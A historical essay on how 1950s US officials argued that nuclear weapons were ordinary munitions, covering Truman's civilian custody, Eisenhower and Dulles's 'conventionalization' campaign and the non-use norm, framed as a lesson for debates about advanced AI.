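# Calling a dangerous technology ordinary: 1950s nuclear doctrine, the norm against nuclear use, and advanced AI

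## The argument that a new weapon is just more of the same

President Dwight Eisenhower told a news conference on March 16, 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else." President Lyndon Johnson rejected this view in *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit* (1964): "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon."

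Through most of the 1950s, the United States government argued that nuclear weapons, especially small ones, were a more powerful version of weapons it already used, and it planned and deployed accordingly. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and governments have come to expect that none will. This shared expectation is the non-use norm, and scholars still disagree about where it came from. Some writers and officials now make a similar argument about advanced AI. They hold that it is ordinary software, or a large but normal innovation, and that existing law and practice are enough to manage it. The nuclear case is useful for studying this kind of argument because it lasted for decades and the officials who made it left minutes of their private discussions.

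### The argument and its three forms

The continuity argument is the claim that a new technology is more of what already exists, so existing rules and habits suffice for it. For weapons, it runs roughly like this:

1. The new weapon does what older weapons do, destroying targets by blast and heat, and differs from them only in how much.
2. The rules and habits that govern older weapons already cope with differences in how much.
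3. Nothing else about the new weapon, such as its side effects or what other countries will do once someone has used it, calls for separate treatment.
4. So the existing rules and habits are enough.

This argument has a basis in the laws of war, which already require attackers to spare civilians and keep destruction in proportion to the military gain, whether they use a rifle or a fleet of bombers. Eisenhower applied to nuclear weapons the limit he would have applied to any bomb. In the wire report *Ike Says Atomic Weapons OK on Military Targets* (1955), he says the hard question begins where nobody can be sure of hitting only military targets. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) traces this position to an old military view that technology is morally neutral and only its use is good or bad. The opposing view was that the weapon itself is out of bounds,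 whatever the target.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing else about the weapon matters. Senator Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, attacked this claim within weeks. According to the newspaper report *Use of Atom Weapons*, he doubted that even tactical atomic weapons were accurate enough to hit only military targets, and he thought the whole doctrine was a wishful attempt to control atomic war. A perfectly accurate weapon would answer the first objection but not the second.

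People have also meant different things by the argument, and different evidence counts against each meaning. Sometimes they are describing the current situation, as Eisenhower did at another news conference, reported in Time, when he called smaller atomic weapons "an almost routine part of our equipment nowadays." Anyone with access to the budgets, stockpiles and release procedures could check that description.

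Sometimes the argument is a prediction, and Tannenwald collects several examples. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council in 1956 that the world would accept nuclear use as soon as people could get hold of the weapons. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles accepted in 1957 that tactical weapons would inevitably become conventional. Lieutenant General James Gavin, who had promoted such weapons inside the Army, expected the same in 1958. He cited their cost, effectiveness and ease of handling, but not what people would think of them. The predictions failed. Tannenwald judges that battlefield uses some American officials once found plausible are now practically unthinkable.

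The argument can also be a prescription that people should treat the weapon as ordinary, whether or not they already do. The bullet remark is an example. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling (2005) read it as more an exhortation than a policy decision. That seems right, because a president would not need to say that a weapon may be used like a bullet if people already saw it that way. In practice the forms of the argument overlap, since a president who describes a weapon as routine is also telling the armed forces how to think about it.

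### Four places where the framing could matter

Calling a nuclear weapon ordinary affects restraint only if it changes what people do. For example, it could change who may decide to use the weapon. As the wire report noted, American law in 1955 left that decision to the President alone, a restriction that does not apply to bullets. If a nuclear shell is ordinary ammunition, the commander who has it seems the natural person to decide, and the law starts to look like an obstacle. Johnson took the opposite view in 1964, insisting that no president could divest himself of the responsibility.

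Whether nuclear weapons count as ordinary also determines who bears the burden of proof. Under the bullet view, the general rules of war apply, and an objector has to show what is wrong with a particular strike. If nuclear weapons are a category of their own, the person who wants to use one has to justify it. Tannenwald argues that later treaties and assurances shifted this burden by increasing the number of forums where a government would have to defend using nuclear weapons.

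What a government builds and plans for has a slower effect. On the day of Eisenhower's remark, the Army announced that it would put 55 tanks, with 220 men inside, two miles from a tactical-size nuclear explosion in Nevada to demonstrate its theory that tank troops could survive and fight on a nuclear battlefield. An army that trains and buys for that battlefield may find in a crisis that the plans it has ready are nuclear ones. This can happen even if nobody has changed their mind about the morality of using nuclear weapons.

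Finally, the argument that a nuclear weapon is like a bullet leaves out precedent. "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," Johnson said in Detroit. Schelling was struck by the number, and took it to imply that the nuclear powers had an investment in those years of non-use, which they would lose if any of them used the weapon. On the bullet view, nobody had happened to need the weapon in those nineteen years, and that had no bearing on whether to use it next time.

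Authority, burden of proof, preparation and precedent can change separately, so a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the others. For example, a government can keep the decision to use nuclear weapons firmly with the president while it builds an army that has little else to fight with.

### Fission, fusion and fallout

A chemical explosive such as TNT releases energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms. A fission weapon splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and this chain reaction spreads quickly through the material before the explosion blows it apart. Pound for pound, fission releases millions of times more energy than TNT. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to heat and squeeze forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. Fusion releases additional energy and many neutrons, which can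 cause more fission.

The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million.

Fission also produces radioactive fragments. When a weapon explodes at or near the ground, the fireball draws up soil and debris, and the fragments stick to them. The heavier particles fall downwind over the following hours as local fallout. Finer particles can travel much farther.

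A tactical nuclear weapon is meant for battlefield targets, and a strategic one is meant for cities or an enemy's long-range forces. The distinction is about the target, not the size, although officials in the 1950s often talked as if tactical weapons were small by definition. The day before Eisenhower's remark, Dulles described them as small bombs and artillery projectiles that could hit military targets precisely without endangering civilian areas. But the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists a 15-kiloton shell that American forces fired from a 280-millimeter gun in Nevada in May 1953. The department gives the same yield for the Hiroshima bomb.

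### A ladder of yields

The heaviest bomb of the Second World War, Britain's Grand Slam, weighed 22,000 pounds. More than half of that was steel, and the explosive filling was equivalent to roughly 6.5 tons of TNT.

The smallest nuclear warhead the United States ever deployed, the W54, weighed 51 pounds. From 1961 the Army carried it in the Davy Crockett, a recoilless gun that soldiers could fire from a jeep and that had a range of 1 to 2.5 miles. The warhead's lowest yield was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, which Brookings' *The Davy Crockett* puts at two to four times the power of the truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

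The largest American nuclear explosion was Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Pierce (2024), *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that scientists had underestimated how much the fusion fuel, lithium deuteride, would add, and that the explosion left a crater more than a mile wide. Fallout contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure for a ban on testing.

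| Explosion | Yield in tons of TNT | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Slam bomb, 1945 | about 6.5 | |
| Davy Crockett warhead, lowest yield, 1961 | 10 | about 1.5 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | 15,000,000 | 1,000 |

The smallest step in the table is from non-nuclear to nuclear weapons, and the enormous jumps all come later, between nuclear weapons. The comparison looks different when weight is included. The Bravo device weighed about 23,500 pounds, hardly more than a Grand Slam, but released over two million times the energy.

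The ranges of nuclear and conventional yields overlap. The Department of Energy lists a weapons-related test of half a ton in June 1957, called Lassen, and another of 1.2 tons in October 1958, called Hamilton. Both were weaker than the Oklahoma City bomb. The list records the yield each device released, not the yield its designers wanted, so a very low figure may mean that the device failed. Schelling stated that by the end of the Eisenhower administration nuclear weapons could be smaller in yield than the largest conventional explosives. This was true of what was technically possible, but the warhead that the Army fielded had a slightly higher yield than the biggest wartime bomb. When the government test-fired two of these warheads from the stockpile in July 1962, they yielded 22 and 18 tons.

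Size also doesn't separate nuclear from conventional weapons if one counts whole bombing campaigns. Tannenwald grants that nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive per pound or per weapon, but enough ordinary bombs can do as much total damage. Matching the energy of the Hiroshima bomb would take about 2,300 Grand Slams, a large but conceivable number.

This is the best evidence for the continuity argument, but it also shows that the argument has no clear limit. If a 10-ton warhead is ordinary because its yield is close to a wartime blockbuster's, then a 20-ton warhead is ordinary because its yield is close to a 10-ton warhead's, and the same reasoning eventually covers the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and tested at Bikini. A single design, the W54, could span a hundredfold range of yields, from 10 tons to 1 kiloton according to Brookings.

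Weapons of equal yield can also have different effects. Academic.ru's *Davy Crockett (nuclear device)*, an encyclopedia entry rather than a technical manual, says the small warhead's radiation would probably be fatal a quarter of a mile away. Ten tons of TNT, the same yield, would give off no radiation. At a press conference on March 15, 1955, Dulles talked of using small nuclear weapons to crater airfields. One of his staff immediately told him that any surface burst, even a small one, would create some local fallout, and recorded the exchange the next day in *Discussion with the Secretary* (1955). Eisenhower publicly accepted the general point the following year. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1956), he said that tests of nuclear weapons of every size produce fallout, and that the amount depends on a weapon's character as well as its size.

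But radiation alone does not settle whether nuclear weapons differ from conventional ones. A nuclear depth charge exploding far out at sea might harm no civilians, and Schelling asked why such a weapon should not count as conventional. He knew of two replies. Some people treated the difference as an axiom and felt that anyone who had to ask would not understand the answer. Others, reasoning as lawyers and negotiators do, argued that people can hold to a line everybody can see, and that once nuclear weapons of any size are used in a war, there is no natural place to stop.

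### Two meanings of "conventional"

Schelling's own answer distinguishes two meanings of "conventional." The word can mean ordinary and familiar, as in conventional clothing or housing, or it can describe something that exists as if by agreement, such as the convention about which side of the road to drive on. A small nuclear weapon might well become conventional in the first sense, given time and enough training exercises. It is not conventional in the second sense, because people have settled on the convention that nuclear weapons are different, and Schelling says that size "was no excuse" for an exception.

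Schelling goes further and claims that "a large part of their uniqueness derives from their being perceived as unique." He says only "a large part", and he does not deny that the scale of nuclear destruction dwarfs anything else. But scale cannot explain why a 10-ton warhead falls under the same prohibition as a 15-megaton one, while a shared perception can. This fits with Tannenwald's point that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it as nuclear weapons got smaller.

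If that is right, a president who calls the bomb ordinary, and acts on it for long enough, might weaken part of what makes it different, even though its yield stays the same. Schelling doubted that talk alone could do this. He thought unspoken conventions can be harder to destroy than written ones because they exist in people's minds rather than on paper that someone can tear up.

Schelling did not think nuclear weapons were unique in this. Eisenhower's argument for using them on strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet, applies equally well to gas. Yet Eisenhower commanded the Allied forces in western Europe in 1944 and 1945 and, as far as Schelling knew, never proposed using gas.

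## Truman sets the atomic bomb apart, 1945–1952

### City bombing or poison gas

Most of the American leaders involved saw the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 as a continuation of what their air forces were already doing. On March 10, American bombers had burned out the center of Tokyo and killed 80,000 to 100,000 people. The atomic bomb immediately killed 70,000 to 80,000 in Hiroshima, according to estimates that Tannenwald collects. In October, an air force study of the new weapon found that it "has not altered our basic concept of the strategic air offensive" and called it an additional weapon. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed soon after the war approved of the decision to use the bomb.

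Poison gas offered a different model, since armies had used it in the First World War but left their stockpiles idle through most of the Second. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the program that built the bomb, used this comparison to argue against a surprise attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) pointed out that the United States had large stocks of gas, and that polls showed Americans would disapprove of using it even to shorten the war. The scientists considered this attitude an irrational product of mass psychology, and conceded that gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets. But they thought that once Americans understood atomic weapons, they might react to them the same way. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, so that the United States could tell the world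 it had the weapon and had not used it.

The 86 percent approval suggests that they misjudged the immediate reaction. Some officials nevertheless worried about the comparison with gas once reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan. The War Department and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to minimize the evidence of radiation sickness, and Tannenwald thinks this worry was a motive. Her evidence is suggestive. In September 1946, Harvey Bundy, a former War Department official, wrote that the bomb was meant to explode high enough that nobody could accuse the United States of using poison gas. The historian Barton Bernstein doubts Bundy's account, arguing that officials gave little thought to radioactivity before Hiroshima and chose the height mainly for its blast effects. If Bernstein is right, the account is poor evidence about 1945, but it still shows what worried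 officials a year later.

### The president takes the decision

On August 10, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, President Harry Truman told the cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Until then, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, the armed forces had orders to drop more bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and did not like killing "all those kids."

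Truman had not ruled out using the bomb again. A British diplomat who met him on August 14, while Washington awaited Japan's surrender, reported that Truman "sadly" saw no alternative to dropping an atomic bomb on Tokyo. The National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) adds that no bomb would have been available for another week, and the surrender soon made the question irrelevant. So the August 10 order mainly changed who decided, since the armed forces could no longer drop a bomb just because it was ready.

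The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave ownership of all fissionable material to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) quotes the clause that let the president direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman gave the commission custody of the existing bombs, so in practice the Air Force could not drop them unless the commission handed them over. Wellerstein (2025) points out that physical custody was separate from authority to order the bombs' use, and for two more years no document settled who had that authority.

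### The meeting of July 21, 1948

The armed forces kept asking for the bombs. On July 21, 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked Truman for the whole stockpile. He argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack, and that troops have to handle a weapon before they can use it well. He added that the military could place the bombs where they might be needed, and that its experience with them would lead to better designs. These would be good arguments for giving the military any new weapon, so Forrestal treated the bomb as ordinary without having to claim that it was.

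David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, argued from national policy. According to Forrestal's record, which is at the National Security Archive, Lilienthal told the meeting that the bomb was "not simply another weapon" and that it had the widest diplomatic implications. Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington then compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after its salesmen hear customers complain. This did not persuade Truman. Wellerstein quotes his reply from Lilienthal's diary, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Truman said the bomb was for wiping out women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it "differently from rifles and cannon and ordinary things like that."

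Army Secretary Kenneth Royall objected that spending 98 percent of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Franck and colleagues had anticipated this argument in 1945. They answered that Americans had also paid for poison gas, and understood that a country might prepare a weapon for use only in an extreme emergency.

Truman's words come from notes by Lilienthal, who was on one side of the dispute. But Lilienthal's diary pages show that he started dictating these notes right after returning to the office (National Security Archive, 1948), and what Truman did next fits them. Within two days Truman told the cabinet that the answer was no. On July 24 he said in a public statement that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities (Truman Library, 1948).

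Truman set the atomic bomb apart by pointing to its civilian victims. This was natural in 1948, when the United States had a small number of large bombs and planned to drop them on cities. But his reason did not obviously cover an atomic shell fired at a tank column. This gap mattered in 1955, when Eisenhower said atomic weapons could be used like bullets, because he was talking about strictly military targets.

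### Ordinary in the plans, special in the chain of command

Royall had also asked, in May 1948, whether the United States intended to use atomic weapons in a war, and who would give the order. The National Security Council, the president's main forum for defense and foreign policy, answered that September in a paper known as NSC 30. The paper directed the armed forces to be ready to use "all appropriate means available, including atomic weapons," and to plan accordingly. It reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president and recommended against deciding in advance whether to use them. The council feared that a debate would raise a moral question with the public too early, and it did not want to give Soviet leaders "the slightest reason" to think the United States might hold back.

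This was an unstable compromise. War planners could treat the bomb as one more available means, and over time their plans would depend on it. The president could still refuse to use it, but refusing might be hard. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, also thought public opinion might force a reluctant president to use atomic weapons, because Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided.

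Truman approved the paper only tacitly, but Wellerstein calls it the first official document to establish the president's sole authority. By 1952 the council's staff had added a procedure that required the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to give their military reasons for any proposed use. The president would then hear from the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Commanders therefore had to justify using the bomb, which they did not have to do for artillery.

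### Weapons of mass destruction

The United Nations meanwhile gave the separate category a name. In January 1946, the General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction." Tannenwald traces this wording to Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research and later recalled thinking mainly of biological weapons. In August 1948, a second UN commission, on conventional armaments, defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effects.

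The definition put the atomic bomb in the same class as poison gas, the association that had worried the War Department. It set no minimum yield, so it would also cover the small battlefield warheads of later years. But it did not prohibit anything, so the United States could accept the category while continuing to plan for atomic war. In 1950 the General Assembly rejected by a wide margin a Soviet proposal to brand the first user of atomic weapons a war criminal.

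Efforts to abolish the weapons had already failed. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. By May 1948 the UN negotiators had reported a deadlock. In NSC 30, the National Security Council concluded that limiting American use of the bomb without an international agreement would be "dangerously delusive."

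### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) reports that Truman, at his first meeting with advisers, ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union joined the fighting, and that nobody present objected. The United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs, but the armed forces did not have custody of a complete one. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and approved sending ten more to Guam, with every component of their bombs except the nuclear cores. Civilian custody let him send a nuclear signal without giving any commander a usable weapon.

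Officials' reasons for not using the bomb in Korea that summer were mostly practical. The Joint Chiefs set aside a suggestion to make atomic weapons available to General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander. Dingman attributes this to doubts about MacArthur's judgment, a wish to keep Europe the priority, and reluctance to use the bomb where it might not be decisive. Pentagon staff argued in a study that the bomb was worth far more as an unused deterrent than for anything it was likely to achieve in Korea.

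Good targets were also hard to find. In a study published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), military analysts looked back at a Chinese army thought to be camped around the village of Taechon in late November 1950. They judged that one bomb could have destroyed it as a functioning force, but gave the intelligence about its location a low rating.

On November 4, Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, wrote that an atomic strike on purely military targets could be effective and cause little civilian damage. He still advised against it (Pauly 2010, *Containing the Atom*). American troops were fighting under the UN's authority, and he expected worldwide repercussions that could leave the United States in a "disadvantageous moral position." Canadian diplomats raised similar concerns in a memorandum of December 3, summarized in the University of Toronto Libraries' *Korea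 and the Atomic Bomb*. They observed that soldiers saw the bomb as "just another weapon," while the public saw it as something more. They feared that using it in Korea could divide the Atlantic alliance and waste the ultimate strategic weapon in a secondary theater.

Some of these reasons would apply to any scarce and expensive weapon, and they would weaken as the stockpile grew. But the worries about allies and moral standing made sense only because many people already regarded the bomb as special, and having more bombs would not remove those worries.

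Truman alarmed the allies at a press conference on November 30, 1950, after China had entered the Korean War in force. Asked whether the United States might use the atomic bomb, he replied, "There has always been active consideration of its use" (Truman Library, 1950). He called it a terrible weapon that should not be used on innocent people, but a moment later described it as "one of our weapons" and said the commander in the field would have charge of its use. The White House issued a correction the same day, saying that by law only the president could authorize the bomb's use and that Truman had not done so.

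Pauly suggests that Truman could not deny considering the bomb without weakening its threat to the Soviet Union. That may explain the first answer, but not why Truman misdescribed who was in charge, since deterrence did not require him to.

Prime Minister Clement Attlee of Britain flew to Washington, and on December 7 Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Truman refused to put this in writing, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better. Jessup (1950) recorded the exchange in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*, of which he kept a single copy. The next day Truman's advisers recalled that senators had objected strongly to a wartime agreement requiring British consent. In the final communiqué, Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the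 promise from their minutes. The British deleted it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

American voters were less hesitant than Truman. By November 1951 a majority supported using atomic weapons in Korea, according to the Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*. Allen had feared that such opinion would force a president to use them, but it did not. The war was still going on when Eisenhower took office in 1953, and the decision passed to him.

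### More bombs, and bigger ones

The nuclear arsenal grew under Truman despite his dislike of the bomb. In the spring of 1948, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that produced the bombs and kept them out of military custody, tested new designs, one of which released nearly twice the energy of the first atomic explosion. According to Wellerstein, Truman remarked that the improved stockpile was "enough to wipe out a good part of the world." He told the commissioners that he never wanted to order the bomb's use again, but that until peace was certain "there's nothing else to do." The stockpile grew from nearly 300 bombs in mid-1950 to more than 800 by the end of 1952.

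After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. In the Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss answered the objection that this would be mass destruction on an unprecedented scale by saying that the atomic bomb had been unprecedented too. This extends the continuity argument to the hydrogen bomb, since a government that has accepted one weapon of unprecedented power can cite it as a precedent for accepting the next.

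Truman approved the hydrogen bomb project on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that reportedly lasted seven minutes. According to Pauly, he asked only whether the Russians could build the weapon. He also told Lilienthal, who opposed the project, that he had always believed the United States should never use such weapons. Truman could approve a weapon he thought should never be used because he valued the bomb as a threat. The National Security Council reasoned the same way in NSC 30, where it credited the atomic bomb with much of Western Europe's sense of security. The more terrible people thought the weapon was, the better it worked as a threat, so treating it as special gave Truman a reason to build it as well as a reason not to use it.

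Two weeks before the decision, Nitze proposed studying a change in war plans so that the United States would use atomic weapons only in retaliation, according to Cornell University Press' *NSC-68*. Pauly quotes McGeorge Bundy, a later national security adviser, as writing that nobody ever presented such a policy to Truman. The policy would have turned Truman's reluctance to use the bomb into a rule that a successor would have had to repeal.

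The custody arrangement was easier to undo. In April 1951, during another crisis in Korea, Truman transferred nine complete bombs to the Air Force. The Atomic Energy Act let him do this and would let the next president transfer the rest.

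## Eisenhower and Dulles try to make nuclear weapons ordinary, 1953–1959

On February 11, 1953, three weeks after Eisenhower took office, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. Dulles called this a "false distinction" and wanted to break it down, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953). At a special meeting of the National Security Council (1953) on March 31, he and Eisenhower agreed that the government would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on using atomic weapons. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use one given world opinion at the time.

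Dulles overstated the Soviet Union's role in setting nuclear weapons apart from other weapons. Truman had told his own officials that the bomb was not a military weapon, and the phrase "mass destruction" came from an American. But Dulles was right that this distinction stood in the way of the new administration's plans. Tannenwald calls the campaign against the distinction "conventionalization." The administration treated nuclear weapons, especially small ones, as ordinary weapons in its planning, and it tried to persuade the public and the allies to accept them as ordinary.

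### Why it looked like common sense

Much of the case for treating nuclear weapons as ordinary was about money. Eisenhower expected the rivalry with the Soviet Union to last indefinitely, and he thought Americans would accept heavy military spending for two or three years but not permanently. Truman's administration had left a plan that called for about $20 billion more. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1953) on October 7, Eisenhower said that the country could "lick the whole world" if it were willing to adopt Hitler's system. He wanted a defense that the United States could afford for decades without becoming a garrison state.

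Nuclear weapons seemed to provide one, since they could make up for the West's shortage of soldiers. But they save money only if the armed forces can count on using them. Otherwise the government has to buy both the nuclear weapons and the troops, ships and aircraft it would need if the president refused to authorize their use. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson asked at the same meeting whether the country intended to use the weapons "on which we are spending such great sums." Eisenhower had made a similar point in February, while discussing a possible atomic strike in Korea. He suggested that if the allies objected, Washington might ask them to supply three or more divisions instead. This was a fair challenge, because anyone who wants to give up a weapon should be able to say what would replace it.

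Deterrence was another reason. Eisenhower told the National Security Council (1953) on October 29 that deterring a war was even more important than winning one, and that nothing deterred like the power to retaliate. An enemy has less to fear from a weapon it thinks the other side is too ashamed to use. By this reasoning, whenever the Soviet Union succeeded in stigmatizing the bomb, it weakened the West without losing any of its own forces.

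The administration wanted to threaten enemies with the bomb while making it seem less terrible, but a threat works partly because people find it terrible. The two aims are easier to combine if people fear the large bombs and get used to the small ones. Small weapons also addressed a worry about credibility, because an enemy might doubt that the United States would destroy Moscow over a minor attack but believe that it would fire an atomic shell.

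Dulles made the moral argument in a December 1954 press statement, which Tannenwald quotes. Many kinds of weapons could cause massive destruction, he said, citing the Allied bombing of German cities, and atomic weapons merely had "greater destructive capacities." If a weapon is wrong because it kills civilians, then burning down a city with ordinary incendiaries is worse than hitting a column of tanks with an atomic shell, and a rule that forbids only the atomic shell seems to permit the worse act. The argument also answered Truman's objection about women and children, as long as the atomic weapon killed only soldiers.

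The argument that nuclear weapons were ordinary depended on smaller warheads, for which people could still imagine a military use. Tannenwald points out that hydrogen bombs made it harder to imagine any meaningful use of large nuclear weapons, because they so clearly violated the old rule that destruction should be in proportion to its purpose.

### "As available for use as other munitions"

Eisenhower did not give Wilson a simple answer to his question in October. He said that nothing would upset the whole world as much as an American announcement of a decision to use these weapons, and he wanted officials to win over the allies before anyone issued a statement. But he told the Joint Chiefs to plan on using nuclear weapons in a general war, meaning an all-out war with the Soviet Union, though not in "minor affairs." Dulles repeated that the government must somehow remove the taboo.

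On October 29 the council adopted a new statement of basic security policy, which became NSC 162/2. Robert Cutler, the president's assistant for national security, listed the "normalization of atomic weapons" among the points on which the policy gave guidance. The key sentence, in paragraph 39b, stated that in the event of hostilities the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions."

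The State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about what the paragraph meant, and each had to explain its view to the president. "Available" could mean that the weapons were in stock and included in war plans, or that commanders were free to use them. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, took the narrower view for the State Department. According to Smith, the paragraph let the armed forces plan on having nuclear weapons, and they should therefore take custody of most of them, but it was not a decision to use the weapons in every conflict. In a limited war, the president would have to consider whether using them would widen the fighting, lose the support of allies, or make the enemy more likely to attack with its own nuclear weapons.

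Smith conceded that there would be no question about retaliating after an "atomic Pearl Harbor," and that the government might be able to approve certain tactical uses in advance. But he did not accept that a sentence comparing nuclear weapons to other munitions had settled the matter. All of his questions concerned how other countries would react, which the continuity argument leaves out.

Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, read the decision much more broadly. He told the council in 1957 that the president had already decided and that the military had based its plans on that decision since 1953.

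The written policy was eventually a compromise between the two departments. The President and the Bomb, an online archive of documents on presidential control, reproduces the relevant paragraphs of NSC 5602/1, the March 1956 version. The United States would now use nuclear weapons "in military operations short of general war" as well as in general war, which went well beyond Eisenhower's guidance of October 1953. But it would use them only "as authorized by the President," so the State Department had won the argument over who decides. Eisenhower added a sentence saying that he would also decide on any advance authorization.

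The same policy paper called for integrating nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal. Yet two paragraphs later it called for consulting allies, if there was time, before deciding to use "nuclear, chemical or bacteriological weapons." Nobody thought it necessary to consult allies before using artillery. So even as officials declared nuclear weapons ordinary, their policy on consultation grouped them with chemical and biological weapons.

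### The allies resist, then sign

Britain and France were the first important audience, and they objected. After meeting them in Bermuda in December 1953, Dulles told the National Security Council that both had shown "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists restarted the war in Korea. Eisenhower understood why, having said in March that the allies expected any atomic war between the two big powers to be fought on their territory.

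A year later, in December 1954, the NATO countries nevertheless accepted much of the American position. They authorized their commanders to base plans on the prompt use of nuclear weapons against a Soviet attack, whether or not the Soviet Union had used them first. The limited size of NATO's forces seems to have mattered more than any change in the allies' views. A memorandum from the White House (1954), written on December 8, gives Eisenhower's view that quick use would be essential to defending Western Europe, given the size of the forces NATO could expect to have. He thought other governments would reach the same conclusion if they studied the question carefully.

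He wanted them to consider only a large, coordinated Soviet attack, which made the question easier. Even so, he meant to leave the Supreme Commander in Europe some discretion to act before consultations were complete. NATO's resolution might say that governments had not yet made their final decisions about carrying out the plans. Eisenhower agreed that, in that case, American officials should tell the British and French privately that the United States remained free to start using atomic weapons if its own forces were in danger. The allies had accepted nuclear weapons as a basis for planning partly because the formal decision to use them still lay ahead.

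### The bullet remark

The public campaign peaked in March 1955, during a confrontation with China over islands held by the Chinese Nationalists. According to The Charlotte News (1955), Dulles said on March 15 that he imagined the United States would use tactical nuclear weapons in any major military clash anywhere in the world. He would not say whether this included defending the disputed islands of Quemoy and Matsu.

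The next day, Charles von Fremd of CBS News asked Eisenhower to comment on what Dulles had said about small atomic weapons and a general war in the Far East. *President Eisenhower's Rational For Using Nuclear Weapons* (2019), a reprint of a Politico article, quotes the cautious start of his answer, in which he declined to "pretend to foresee the conditions of any particular conflict." He then compared the weapons to a bullet, limited the comparison to strictly military targets, and finished, "yes, of course they would be used."

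People who quote only the bullet comparison usually leave out the refusal to predict and the condition about targets. But the full answer is stronger in one way, because it goes beyond permitting nuclear use ("I see no reason why they shouldn't") to forecasting it ("of course they would").

Dulles may not have known much about the weapons he was describing. According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), Gerard Smith, the adviser who corrected him on fallout after his press conference, also explained that the Air Force would never accept tactical weapons as a substitute for strategic bombing. Dulles then objected to the statement that megaton strikes on the Soviet Union would cause tremendous destruction of life and property. Smith had to wait for a more private occasion to answer him properly, because others in the room lacked the necessary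 security clearance. Dulles later learned that successful strikes would cause tens of millions of Russian casualties.

Military lawyers made the same argument more quietly. Tannenwald dates the first formal American statement defending the legality of nuclear use to 1955. That year the Navy's manual *Law of Naval Warfare* permitted nuclear weapons against military objectives because no rule expressly prohibited them. The Army took a similar position in *The Law of Land Warfare* in July 1956.

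### Policy, exhortation or bluff

It is unclear whether Eisenhower and Dulles meant what they said. Schelling read Eisenhower's bullet remark as exhortation, but it can be read just as naturally as a deterrent signal. Both men spoke during a crisis with China, and Dulles's refusal to be specific about the islands is what one would expect if he wanted Beijing to worry.

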